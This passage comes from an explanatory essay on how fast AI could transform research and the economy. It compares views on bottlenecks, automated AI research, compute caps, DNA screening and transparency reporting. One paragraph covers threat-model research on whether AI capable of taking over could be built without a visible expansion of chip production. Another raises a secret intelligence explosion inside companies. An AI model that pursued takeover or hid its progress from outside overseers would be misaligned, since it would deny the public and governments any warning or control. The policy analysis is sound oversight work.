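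A simpler objection is that slow adoption protects society only from harms that depend on adoption. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI system with its patients, but a criminal group attacking the hospital needs no ethics approval, has no old equipment to connect, and loses little if the system makes an error. AI companies also adopt AI quickly, as their own figures on AI-written code show, and a feedback loop would run inside those companies. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest about jobs and economic growth, and weaker about misuse and developments inside AI companies.

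Their answer on misuse is that the best defences are usually outside the model. An AI system asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether the email will be used for fraud, but a mail provider or a bank may catch the fraud later. This approach works well when each attack does limited damage and defenders can learn from it, but poorly when a single attack could be catastrophic.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

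Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts many of the same limits and still expects enormous change. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an economist's question. A farmer can ask how much more another worker or another field would add to the harvest, and Amodei asks how much more intelligence would add to a given task, and what holds it back when the answer is "not much". He names five things:

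- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- problems that are chaotic or otherwise too complex for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

Amodei thinks intelligence can find ways around some of these limits over time, for example with better measuring instruments or by replacing animal experiments with experiments in a dish, and that only the laws of physics are truly fixed. He guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. This is the same plain tenfold speed-up as before, and he reaches it after starting with a list of bottlenecks.

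Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett criticised this picture in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They argue that research has contributed less to economic growth than people in AI assume, and that researchers do a lot besides reasoning, such as running equipment and coordinating with others. An AI system that could do all of that could also do most other jobs. If they are right, the public would see AI spreading through ordinary work before science sped up tenfold, so everyone would have more warning than in Amodei's account. But AI research needs less equipment than most sciences, so it might be the exception.

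*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about AI's benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries that AI could give people who want to cause mass harm the ability to do it. Few people with the training to make a biological weapon want to use one, partly because the training takes years of discipline. An AI system that supplied the knowledge to anyone who asked would remove that protection. His five limits apply to attackers as much as to medical researchers, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that one of them still applied in 2025, but an attacker doesn't need a tenfold improvement in all of biology.

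### Where growth can be seen or slowed

These views imply different amounts of warning. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have decades, and problems will show up in particular industries while still small. They recommend *resilience*, which includes better defences, more competition and early evidence about harms. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. technologik also sees time to upgrade institutions, partly by having them use AI. On Greenblatt's figures, there might be about a year, and for most of it the developments would happen inside a company whose best systems the public hasn't seen.

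Growth that needs factories would be much easier to notice than growth from software alone, which could happen in existing data centres. Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether developers could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise the production of computing power more than tenfold. They think it may be possible, and that the answer matters a great deal for policy. A tenfold expansion of chip production would involve mines, power stations and construction sites in several countries. Other governments and companies could see it happening, and many of them would take part.

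Computing power is also the obvious thing to restrict to slow AI progress, since only a few companies can make advanced chips. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that compute is already one of the limits on its research and may matter more as other limits ease. But a cap on new chips wouldn't prevent the first-year jump that Greenblatt describes, because his estimate already assumes no growth in computing power. The cap would affect later progress, which slows with every doubling if *r* is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed. Davidson's lasting speed-up depends on that stock continuing to grow. Preventing the jump itself would require limiting how much of their existing computing power companies give to automated research.

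Controlling computing power is less effective when an explosion is more likely, because both happen when AI researchers can easily make up for scarce chips. The control works well when computing power is a severe bottleneck, but an explosion was unlikely in that case anyway.

Experiments offer another checkpoint, especially in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can screen both orders and customers, and regulators already license the most dangerous work. These checks don't depend on knowing how capable the latest model is. But they add cost and delay to legitimate research, including vaccine research, so it makes sense to limit them to the few steps that matter most.

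Outsiders depend on companies for information about the software loop. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found the existing evidence on automated AI research insufficient for forecasting where it is heading. Almost all of that evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company releases, and the first transparency laws don't require companies to disclose the relevant indicators. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. Such limits need a trusted measure of capability, and current measures tend to stop working just when models are improving fastest.

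Support for slowing AI development now extends well beyond people who expect an intelligence explosion. According to Clark, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a 2026 statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders from OpenAI and Google. The statement asks for the means to slow down but does not ask for a slowdown.

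In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and some of their critics agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They also agreed on transparency and auditing. A rule that made companies report how much of their research AI does, and how long each round takes, would be useful to both sides. It would impose little burden if progress stayed slow, and if progress sped up, the reports might be the only warning to reach anyone outside the company.
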